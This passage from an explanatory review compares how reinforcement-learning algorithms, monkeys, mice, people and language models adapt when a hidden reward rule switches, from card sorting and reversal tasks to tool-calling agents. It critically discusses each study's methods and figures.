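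To detect a change of group, the agent starts each task with a few probing actions outside the directions it has learned. If the group is the same, the rewards for these actions are only noise. If the rewards clearly differ from the usual noise, the task does not belong to the group. After several such tasks in a row, the agent starts learning a new set of directions.

The equivalent in card sorting would be putting a card on a pile that is wrong under the current rule to see whether it earns a reward. But this would waste rewards, because an agent that follows its rule will discover a switch from its first error.

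Qin and colleagues compare the algorithm's regret, or lost reward, with that of methods that learn every task separately. For S tasks from m successive groups, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret grows as follows:

| Method | Growth of regret | With d = 50, r = 3, N = 10,000, S = 1,000, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning each task separately | S d √N | 5,000,000 |
| Learning the shared directions | d r √(mSN) + S r √N | 1,800,000 |
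| Knowing the shared directions in advance | S r √N | 300,000 |

The figures in the last column show only relative sizes. The benefit depends on how long each group lasts, because d r √(mSN) is smaller than S d √N only if a group contains more than r² tasks on average, which is nine in this example. If every task came from a new group, the bound for the shared-direction method would be about three times the bound for separate learning.

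These bounds do not apply to the card-sorting experiment. The proofs assume noisy rewards, a continuous range of actions and many rounds on each task, whereas card sorting has four piles and a new card on every trial. The proofs also assume the agent knows N, d, r and when each task begins.

The comparison with Q-learning was also unfair. The researchers built the card matrix by hand, so their agent started with the cards already compared to the piles. Neither Q-learning agent had this help. The large difference in scores therefore shows the value of a good description of the cards, but not that the algorithm could have found this description itself. A fairer test would have given a Q-learning agent the same matrix and one weight for each attribute, but the researchers report no such test.

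### One table for each environment

Context Q-learning, which Padakandla and colleagues developed, needs no hand-built description. It keeps a separate Q-table for each environment and updates only one at a time. When a detector finds a change in the agent's record of states, rewards and next states, the agent leaves the current table unchanged and moves to the next. If the environment alternates between A and B, two tables are enough for any number of switches, and the agent resumes learning about A where it left off.

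The agent works through a list that gives the order of the environments in advance, so it does not infer which one it is in. This leaves out a large part of the problem of a hidden sorting rule, where the next rule could be either of the other two.

RLCD, an earlier method by other researchers, infers which environment it is in. It learns a model of the transitions and rewards in each environment and checks which model best predicts recent events. If all of them predict badly, it creates a new one. It does not need to be given the order or number of environments in advance. But in Padakandla and colleagues' simulations, it created more than four models when the environment changed only once and two should have been enough. Unnecessary models leave less data for training each one.

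The researchers tested Context Q-learning on randomly generated problems and two simulated applications. They compared it with plain Q-learning, RLCD, UCRL2 and RUQL. UCRL2 estimates the transitions and rewards, chooses actions optimistically, and restarts its estimates from time to time. RUQL is a variant of Q-learning that repeats its updates. In the table, higher rewards and lower costs are better, and a dash means the paper reports no result.

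| Test | Context Q-learning | Q-learning | UCRL2 | RUQL | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, one change in 2,000 steps | 366 | 287 | 177 | 103 | 91 |
| Reward, A-B-A-B in 4,000 steps | 946 | 867 | 440 | 253 | – |
| Cost, sensor that harvests energy | 499 | 676 | – | 804 | – |
| Cost, traffic lights at one junction | 1,100 | 1,400 | – | – | – |

When the environment changed only once, Context Q-learning earned 27% more than plain Q-learning. After the change, Context Q-learning started a new table at zero, while plain Q-learning had to overwrite its old values. Neither environment returned, so the advantage can't come from remembering an old one. Both methods earned far less than the 539 earned by an agent that knew the two environments in advance and only had to detect the change.

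Context Q-learning's advantage shrank to 9% in the alternating test, where memory should have made a bigger difference. The gap of 79 is also small next to the standard deviation of Context Q-learning's results, 147. Plain Q-learning did well, and much better than UCRL2 and RUQL.

Missed changes may be part of the reason. In a separate test on small problems, where the agent knew each environment, the detector raised no false alarms but found only 75% of the changes. On larger problems it found every change. An agent that simply moves to the next table on a list at each alarm cannot easily recover from a miss. If it misses the switch from A to B, it uses table A for environment B, then moves to table B at the next alarm, just as A returns. It keeps using the wrong table until another mistake puts it back in step.

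The tests on the two applications came closer to measuring memory. The sensor had to decide how much energy to spend on sending data, and the average energy supply changed halfway through training. The researchers then tested what the agents had learned on both environments in order. Plain Q-learning had a single table, which suited only the second environment. Context Q-learning could use the right table for each, and its cost was 26% lower. In the traffic simulation, where the number of vehicles changed halfway through, its cost was 21% lower.

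Context Q-learning would not work in card sorting with blocks of 20 trials. Padakandla and colleagues explain that the number of samples the detector needs depends on how many combinations of state, reward and next state can occur, and card sorting has 64 × 2 × 64 = 8,192. The agent would also have to fill three tables, and it could not tell from its results which table to use until it had filled them.

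### Monkeys that switch quickly and relearn slowly

Animals face the same difficulty, since they can only infer which rule applies after they have learned what the rules are. Bouchacourt, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task*, studied both processes in two macaques. On each trial, a monkey saw an object whose colour lay somewhere between red and green and whose shape lay somewhere between a rabbit and a T. It answered by looking at one of four corners of the screen. There were three rules, which used two diagonals of the screen:

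| Rule | Correct responses | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Shape-A | Rabbit: upper left. T: lower right | A |
| Colour-A | Green: upper left. Red: lower right | A |
| Colour-B | Red: upper right. Green: lower left | B |

The rule switched once the monkey was performing well. The switches were only partly hidden, because the screen flashed at each one but did not show the new rule. The diagonal changed every time, so colour-B alternated with one of the other two rules.

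The monkeys found the right diagonal almost immediately. Monkey S nearly always tried diagonal B after a flash. If that was wrong, it moved to diagonal A within five trials in 97% of shape-A blocks and 94% of colour-A blocks. But finding the right corner on diagonal A took much longer. Under colour-B, the monkey was right on 81% of first trials and reached 91% after 20 trials. After 50 trials, it was right on only 77% of trials under shape-A and 78% under colour-A.

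Bouchacourt and colleagues first tried to reproduce this behaviour with Q-learning. They gave their model help of a kind the card-sorting agents lacked, supplying the colour and shape categories as inputs and resetting its weights to their starting values at every switch so that it had nothing to unlearn. It still learned too slowly, finding diagonal A within five trials in fewer than 60% of blocks. After 20 trials it was still choosing the wrong diagonal more than a fifth of the time, while monkey S did so on at most 2% of trials. The model also learned all three rules at about the same speed. But the researchers set its learning rate to match the monkeys' choices as closely as possible, not to earn the most reward, so the result does not show how fast such an agent could learn.

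The next model was given all three rules exactly and only had to infer which one applied. It switched diagonals as quickly as the monkeys. But colour-A and colour-B require the same judgement of colour, so the model predicted nearly equal accuracy under both. For colours between red and green, monkey S was 28 percentage points more accurate under colour-B in the first 50 trials, while the model's difference was only 4 points. Making the model's colour perception more or less precise changed its accuracy under both rules together, so no setting could reproduce the monkey's difference.

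A hybrid model fitted much better. It inferred which diagonal was in use and learned a separate set of weights for each by trial and error. Only one rule used diagonal B, so its weights were still correct whenever colour-B returned, but the weights for diagonal A had to change each time one of its two rules replaced the other. The model reproduced the fast change of diagonal and gave a difference of 26 points between the two colour rules.

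Some objects had the same correct response under shape-A and colour-A, which allowed a further test. A green rabbit, for example, always belonged in the upper left when diagonal A was in use. If the monkey kept one set of weights for both rules, it should have made few errors on these objects. Early in these blocks, monkey S was right on 94% of them, compared with 57% of the objects on which the rules disagreed. The hybrid model was right on 92% and 61%, and the model with perfect knowledge on 75% and 72%. Q-learning did worse on the objects where the rules agreed.

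On this account, the monkeys had stored two rules, although the task had three. More practice would probably not have helped, since their behaviour had already stabilised. Bouchacourt and colleagues suggest that the shared diagonal made two of the rules hard to tell apart, or that keeping a third rule in mind wasn't worth the effort. They also say that sharing a diagonal might cause interference even when an animal knows which rule applies. Both monkeys showed broadly the same pattern, but data from two animals on one task aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

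### Evidence from mice

Mice can also switch rules without relearning them. Cole, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-error signals in anterior cingulate cortex drive task-switching*, trained mice to respond either to images or to smells. In the smell blocks, the mice still saw the images on most trials but had to ignore them. When an image block began, the expected smell did not arrive. The mice made just one error before switching in 63% of these cases, excluding those in which a mouse responded to the image by luck.

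A standard trial-and-error model with one table, fitted to the same data, changed its behaviour too slowly. A model with two tables and an estimate of which one applied could reproduce the rapid switches. It still did so after the researchers froze both tables, so switching required no further learning. The cue in this experiment was a missing smell rather than a missing reward, which makes the change easier to notice than a new sorting rule.

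The researchers also used light to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The mice they tested made 19% of their switches after one error, down from 39% without silencing. Once the mice switched, they told the images apart almost as well as before. Silencing this region seems to have disrupted the inference while leaving the stored rules mostly intact.

In *Change point estimation by the mouse medial frontal cortex*, Murphy, Wang and colleagues found signs that mice also anticipate switches. They recorded 31 mice on a reversal task in which one spout gave water 70% of the time and the other 10%. A reversal came after ten choices of the better spout and then a random number of further trials, up to 30. The longer a block had lasted, the more often the mice tried the worse spout before the reversal, and the faster they adapted afterwards. A standard Q-learning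 agent would not be expected to do this, because its values record past rewards and not the age of the block. But the mice were not ideal observers. The chance of a reversal stayed at about 1 in 11 on each further trial until near the limit, so a longer wait alone was little reason to expect a reversal more strongly.

### What people remember about past rewards

Qin and colleagues say that healthy people usually do very well at card sorting, but they report no human scores for blocks of 20 trials. The clinical test cannot provide those scores because it has no fixed block length. People do come close to elimination in the simpler two-option task without noise, where they nearly always switched after a single missing reward.

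In a much larger study, *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues question whether incremental value learning describes people well at all. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points, with payments that drifted independently over 150 trials. They fitted several models to most of the participants and tested how well each predicted the choices of others. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

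| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Best version of Q-learning | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with a neural network in place of the update formula | 60.8% |
| Updates can also depend on the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent neural network | 68.3% |

Replacing the update formula with a flexible network made almost no difference, and the network learned a formula close to the original one. The weakness was therefore how little information the model carried from one trial to the next, rather than the exact form of the update. Adding a separate memory closed the whole gap to the unrestricted network. Some parts of this memory tracked the last few rewards, and others tracked the entire history.

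People respond to whether rewards are rising or falling, which a single value doesn't record. Suppose an option starts with a value of 50 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the option gives rewards of 40 and then 60, its value ends at 52.5. If it gives 80 and then 60, its value ends at 62.5, so a Q-learning agent is more likely to repeat the choice when the reward has fallen. Eckstein and colleagues found that people were more likely to repeat it when the reward had risen.

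The results from this task show that people use more of their history than one running estimate per option can hold, which inferring a rule would also require. But the task had no hidden rules or abrupt switches, so the results do not show that people store rules and infer which one applies. The comparison also concerns how well the models predict people's choices, not how much reward the models earn.

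### When the new rule is not in the store

Inference is fast because it considers only a few possibilities, and it fails when the right one is not among them. Suppose the new rule is to put each card one pile to the right of its colour match, wrapping from the last pile to the first. Sorting by colour is now always wrong, and sorting by shape or number is right for a quarter of the cards. An agent that can choose only among colour, shape and number will never do better than chance. A table-based agent would do far better in a long block, because it can learn any rule that assigns each card to a pile.

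With noise-free feedback, the agent can at least detect that the new rule isn't one it has stored. About three trials after the switch, on average, its results will have ruled out all three stored rules. Either the rule is new or it has switched twice in quick succession, and a second switch so soon is unlikely if blocks last 20 trials. But the agent still has to learn the new rule by some slower method.

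Noisy feedback makes it harder to tell a new rule from a run of bad luck. An agent that infers a new rule too readily creates extra models, as RLCD does. If it infers one too rarely, it uses the new results to update what it learned under an old rule. For example, when an environment is missing from its list, Context Q-learning updates whichever table comes next and may overwrite values it will need later.

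Qin and colleagues' general algorithm learns new shared directions for unfamiliar tasks, but its card-sorting version depends on the three columns of the matrix. If the rule depended on the cards' background colour, no list of three numbers would fit the results, and the researchers would have to add a fourth column.

Storing more rules makes such gaps less likely and slows identification only a little. If an agent had 100 stored rules that assigned cards to piles independently of one another, it would identify the right one from noise-free feedback in roughly eight trials, making about six errors. In blocks of 20 trials, its accuracy would fall from 93% to about 70%. The designers would still have to supply the 100 rules, or give the agent enough experience to learn them.

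## Agents that adapt from their history without changing their weights

Designers can train a network on many tasks with different rules, instead of listing the possible rules by hand. The network learns both the rules and how to tell which one applies. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it adapts only through its *interaction history*, the record of past actions and outcomes that it can read when it acts.

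### How a network learns to learn

Researchers call this approach *meta-reinforcement learning*. Early versions used a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one trial to the next. On each trial, the network combines the hidden state with what it sees now, its last action and its last reward:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, s_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})

The weights determine the function f, and the network chooses its action based on h_t. Two histories that end with the same card can therefore lead to different choices. A Q-learning agent can change its choice for a given card only by updating its table.

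*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how RL² is trained. The agent plays several episodes of each task before moving to the next. Its hidden state resets at the start of each task but carries over between episodes of the same task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. Later rewards can make up for an early mistake that reveals something useful, so training favours networks that explore first and then use what they find. At test time, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes.

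Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, describe the outcome as one learning algorithm inside another. The outer algorithm slowly trains the network's weights. The trained network's activity then works as a second algorithm, which can be quite different from the first and uses whatever the training tasks have in common. For example, if the two options in a reversal task always swap rewards, the network can learn to treat a loss on A as evidence for B.

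*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) connects these two speeds of learning to the brain. It cites a reversal experiment in which learning across sessions relied on synaptic changes in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on that region's activity.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can also adapt without changing its weights, and it doesn't need a recurrent hidden state. It reads the record of earlier trials as part of its input, and its attention weights determine how much each past trial affects the next choice. One way to train it is *algorithm distillation*, which Run and Ding describe as training a model on the histories of another learning algorithm. These histories might show thousands of agents starting with no knowledge of their task and gradually improving. To predict their next actions,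 the model has to improve at the same pace, and it does so with fixed weights. The model is likely to inherit any weakness of the original algorithm, including a slow response to switches in the reward rule.

### One reversal, trial by trial

Suppose a network has trained on many versions of the 80/20 reversal task, in which the options swap with a probability of 1/40 before each trial. The best it can learn is to act as if it tracked the probability that option A is better. Run and Ding point out that it need not store that number anywhere, as long as its choices change as they would if it did.

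The table follows such a network after a long run of wins on A. The options swap just before trial 1.

| Trial | Choice | Outcome | Probability that A is better on the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | A | Win | 97% |
| 1 | A | Loss | 86% |
| 2 | A | Win | 94% |
| 3 | A | Loss | 78% |
| 4 | A | Loss | 47% |
| 5 | B | Win | 20% |
| 6 | B | Loss | 49% |
| 7 | B | Win | 21% |

The lucky win on trial 2 delays the network's switch to B until trial 5, and the loss on trial 6 almost makes it switch back. Its weights don't change during these seven trials.

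### Why training has to include switches

Suppose the same network had trained only on tasks in which the better option stayed the same throughout. Every past trial would then be equally relevant to which option is better now, so the best policy would count them all equally. Each win on A would multiply the odds that A is better by 4, and each loss would divide them by 4.

After 20 trials on A with 16 wins and four losses, the odds are 4¹², or about 17 million to 1. The first four trials in the table, three losses and one win, lower them only to about a million to 1. After the switch, the odds take another 20 trials on average to become even, as long as the block that built them up. With blocks of equal length, this network would prefer A nearly all the time, so it would be right in every other block and win about 50% of trials, the same as choosing at random. A real network might do somewhat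 better because its memory is imperfect.

The network trained with switches never exceeds 97% confidence, or odds of about 30 to 1, after any number of wins. A few losses are therefore enough to change its choice.

Run and Ding define the value of one item of history as the agent's expected future reward with the whole history minus its expected future reward without that item. In a stable task, a recorded win on A has a positive or zero value, but after a reversal its value is negative until A is rewarded again. Run and Ding therefore warn against blaming every failure after a reward switch on a model's lack of capacity. The model may have trained on data in which old evidence never became invalid, or the surrounding system may have given it the wrong records.

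They also recommend testing each memory mechanism in two cases, one where the agent should discard old evidence and one where it should recover it. An agent that reads only the last few trials can pass the first test, and one that relies on its entire history can do well when old rules return, but neither has solved the problem. The history must also contain both the old and new evidence. If the experimenter clears it when the rule changes, the agent gets a clean start that a hidden rule change would not give it.

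Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, examined what a transformer can achieve in principle. For a transformer trained to imitate an algorithm suited to changing environments, they prove essentially the same bound on dynamic regret as Wei and Luo stated for MASTER, plus terms for imperfect training. By comparison, a transformer that imitates LinUCB, a bandit algorithm for stable tasks, has a bound proportional to the number of trials T in a changing environment.

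The training terms limit the theorem's practical use. One of them grows as T²/√N, where T is the number of trials and N is the number of training histories. To keep it from exceeding √T, training needs at least T³ histories, or a billion for a task of 1,000 trials. The theorem shows that a transformer can represent a good strategy for changing tasks, but ordinary training may not find one. The proof takes its assumptions from Wei and Luo's work on MASTER, so the dispute over that method's proof may affect this one. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that trained transformers matched or outperformed the expert algorithms.

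### Language models on reversals without noise

A language model can also use a list of past choices and outcomes to adjust its next choice without changing its weights. But its training data is mostly other material, so only experiments can show whether it has learned to rely less on old evidence.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested this with four made-up words such as "baf" and "zir". Each word had one correct answer, "left" or "right", which earned $25 or $5. The other answer earned nothing. At a hidden switch, the correct answer reversed for all four words at once. After one error on "baf", a player who understood the task could answer "zir" correctly without having seen it since the switch. A Q-learning agent would have to relearn each word separately.

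Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the trial just after the first error was significantly above chance. In those sessions, accuracy fell to nearly zero at the switch, then recovered on the next trial to over 90% for people and about 80% for open-weight models. These figures are high partly because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions by accuracy on that same trial.

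Inference was significantly less common in models than in people. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast (run without its reasoning mode) generally showed it more often than the open-weight Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Among the open-weight models, larger ones tended to show it more often (correlation 0.83). The researchers had only 27 sessions from the four proprietary models, compared with 328 from open-weight models and 41 from people.

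In sessions with inference, the upper layers of open-weight models tended to represent the current rule in the same way whichever word was on the screen. Further training on records of the task strengthened this pattern, raising one measure of it by about 33% and another by about 13%. When the researchers instead trained the upper layers directly towards the pattern, sessions with inference became 2.7 times as common. These results are good evidence that the pattern contributes to the behaviour, and that records of a switching task help to produce it.

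### Language models on noisy reversals

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 with noisy feedback. The models chose between two planets, E and V, for 250 trials, and each choice won or lost 100 coins. The chances of winning followed one of three hidden rules: 80% on E and 20% on V, 20% on E and 80% on V, or 50% on both.

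The rule switched when at least 7 of the last 10 choices under it were on target, or after 16 trials if that never happened. Under the 50/50 rule, the target was the planet that had been worse before. The rules followed a set order on the fixed schedule, while either of the other two rules could come next on the random schedule. Each model completed 200 runs per schedule.

The prompt listed every earlier choice and outcome, and included a warning that the better planet might change several times and would still sometimes lose. The models had to answer with one letter and no explanation.

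In the table, *lose-shift* is how often the agent changed planet after a loss, excluding losses just before a switch. *Perseveration* is the number of consecutive choices of the previously better planet after a switch.

| Agent | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration (trials) | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.04 | 19.6 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.04 | 27.4 | 117.6 |
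| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.2 | 126.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.21 | 10.1 | 136.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.3 | 120.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.21 | 10.9 | 131.1 |
| Humans | Reference data | 0.50 | 2.9 | 137.4 |

All three models persevered much longer than people, yet Gemini-3-Flash nearly matched the human total on the random schedule. Total wins are a weak measure of adaptation here. Under all three rules the two chances of winning add up to 100%, so random choice wins 125 of 250 trials on average, only about 12 fewer than people won. Fast learners are also at a disadvantage, because choosing the better planet often enough triggers the next switch. DeepSeek-V3.2 still clearly failed on the fixed schedule, where its 84 wins were far below the 125 expected from random choice. The human figures appear to come from an earlier experiment, so small differences from them mean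 little.

The perseveration figures also need careful reading. DeepSeek-V3.2's averages exceed 16 trials, the longest a rule could last, because the count continues into later blocks until the agent changes planet. On the random schedule, the same planet can be best before and after a 50/50 stretch, which should happen in about a quarter of the blocks that enter the count. Staying with that planet is then correct but still counts as perseveration under the paper's definition. This may partly explain why all three models persevered longer on the random schedule while losing less reward after switches.

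Staying after one loss can be the right choice. In a simplified task without the 50/50 rule, where the planets have a 1/12 chance of swapping before each trial, an ideal observer on a winning run would stay after one loss and move after two in a row. A lose-shift rate below the human one could therefore be reasonable, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of 0.04 is too low to keep up with the swaps.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a form of Q-learning with separate learning rates for wins and losses. On the fixed schedule, the fitted rate for losses was 0.026 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.117 for GPT-5.2 and 0.260 for Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 0.755 for people. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an option valued at +1 would need 27 losses in a row to fall to zero at DeepSeek-V3.2's rate, six at GPT-5.2's, three at Gemini-3-Flash's and one at the human rate.

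Slow learning from losses does not explain everything, since Gemini-3-Flash learned about equally fast from wins and losses. In the fitted model, however, even a small difference in value led it to choose the better-rated planet almost every time. In a second version of the fitted model, a win on one planet also lowered the value of the other. This effect was especially strong for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, which would have to reverse both changes after a switch. Wang and colleagues caution that these numbers describe behaviour and do not show that the language models compute Q-values. A fast human learning rate, for instance, may reflect people inferring that the rule has changed.

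### When a tool stops working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, studied the problem in a more practical setting. Language model agents called software tools to complete tasks such as finding a meeting time. Three groups of tools did the same job under different names, but only one group worked at any time. The working group changed without notice, and a call to either of the other groups returned only a failure message. Unlike the planets, the tools gave feedback without noise.

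Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then copied each session and continued it in three ways: group A worked again, group B kept working (the control), or group C worked for the first time. Most of the analysis covers 16 runs per model for each continuation, and some sessions had another switch later.

For each stretch k after a possible switch, Ye measured the share s_k of calls to the three groups that went to the working one. *Set-shifting accuracy* is the product of these shares:

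Φ = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_K

An agent that sent half its calls to the working group in each of two stretches would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Task completion* is measured separately, and a turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, makes the supporting calls the task needs and avoids forbidden actions such as sending an email without permission. An agent that called all three groups on every turn could complete every task, but its accuracy over two stretches would be 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.11.

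The table gives accuracy followed by task completion for the three continuations.

| Model | Back to group A | Still group B | New group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.27 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.98 | 0.14 / 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.41 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.38 / 0.66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.31 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 0.60 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.45 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.15 / 0.39 |

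GPT-5.5's accuracy was equally low whether group B kept working or group A returned, so the second switch cannot be the main cause. The model usually called the working group along with others, which completes the task but wastes calls. The ordinary prompt did not tell it to avoid unnecessary calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results look more like perseveration, since a switch roughly halved its accuracy and left more tasks unfinished. But Ye points out that calling the wrong group counts as perseveration only if the agent had settled on that group beforehand. In some sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro settled early on a group that did not work and stayed with it.

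All four models completed the fewest tasks when the working group was new. By then they had succeeded many times with other groups but never with group C.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. Averaged over the continuations, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo-V2.5's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's from 0.25 to 0.32. GPT-5.5 could evidently track which group worked once it had a reason to choose just one. The two weaker models received the same instruction and failure messages but mostly did not act on them. Each model had only eight runs with the instruction, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

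The instruction suits tools that either work or fail. In an 80/20 task, an agent that switched options after every loss would choose the worse option a fifth of the time, even if the rule never changed. Over a long block, it would win 68% of trials, compared with 80% for an agent that stayed with the better option.

### Why card-sorting results look better

Three card-sorting studies report much more favourable results. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 120 people over 64 cards. The rule changed after eight correct sorts in a row, and the instructions warned both the models and the people that it could change. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct sorts than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 made as many as people did. The models came close to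 a strategy of sorting by the same attribute after "correct" and trying another after "incorrect", much like Ye's instruction.

All the models except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people showed the opposite pattern. This does not mean that the models were rigid, because even a perfect player usually has to follow the old rule and make one perseverative error to discover a hidden switch. A player who makes few other errors will therefore have mostly perseverative ones.

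Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, found that models did far better on the 64-card test when they reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the test with the cards described in text, and scored the number of rules completed on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models had to answer directly, the best, Claude, averaged 0.10. When they reasoned first, Claude scored 1.00, Gemini 0.96 and GPT-4o 0.92, compared with 0.95 for 30 people. Each model had 10 runs per condition.

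The models might have recognised a famous test from their training data. To check this, Hao and colleagues replaced the cards with alien planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results were similar, so they did not depend on the familiar wording, although the structure of the test could still have helped the models.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* covers 10 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning switched on. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of cards the player needed to reach five correct sorts in a row. A player who makes one error when the rule changes and none afterwards scores 5/6, or 0.83. Eleven people averaged 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, and the best models reached or exceeded the human range on text.

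Models did worse when they saw the cards as images. On images, the weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, either drifting away from it or returning to one that feedback had eliminated. Automatic notes restating the current guess and the feedback seemed to help most on the harder image version, but that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. These models have separate difficulties with reading the history and keeping track of what it implies.

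The differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement with the noisy reversal results.

| Experiment | Models | Feedback | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, card sorting | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Always correct | Direct, or after written reasoning |
| Li and colleagues, card sorting | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | Always correct | A choice of card, after a warning that the rule could change |
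| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, card sorting | Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Always correct | With reasoning |
| Zeng and Wang, reversal | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Always correct | "Left" or "right" |
| Wang and colleagues, reversal | DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5.2 | Noisy | One letter, no explanation |
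| Ye, tools | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Always correct | Tool calls, several allowed per turn |

In card sorting, one error can rule out the old rule, and a model that writes out its reasoning can work through the alternatives. In the planet task, a model has to weigh many uncertain outcomes and answer immediately. Hao and colleagues' results show that banning written reasoning can by itself lower a model's score from human level to near zero, even without noise. The one-letter answer format may partly explain the poor scores of DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2.

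Model quality is a less likely explanation, because older models did well at card sorting and newer ones did badly on the planets task. It matters more within a single experiment, as the models' uneven responses to Ye's instruction show. Noise and missing reasoning cannot explain the tool results, because the failure messages were reliable and Ye set the models to a medium level of reasoning where the software allowed it. In the tool experiment, the agents could call several groups at once and were not told to settle on one.

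None of these experiments tested the same model on the noisy task both with and without written reasoning, so the separate effects of noise and answer format are still unknown. They also included no model newer than those Ye tested.
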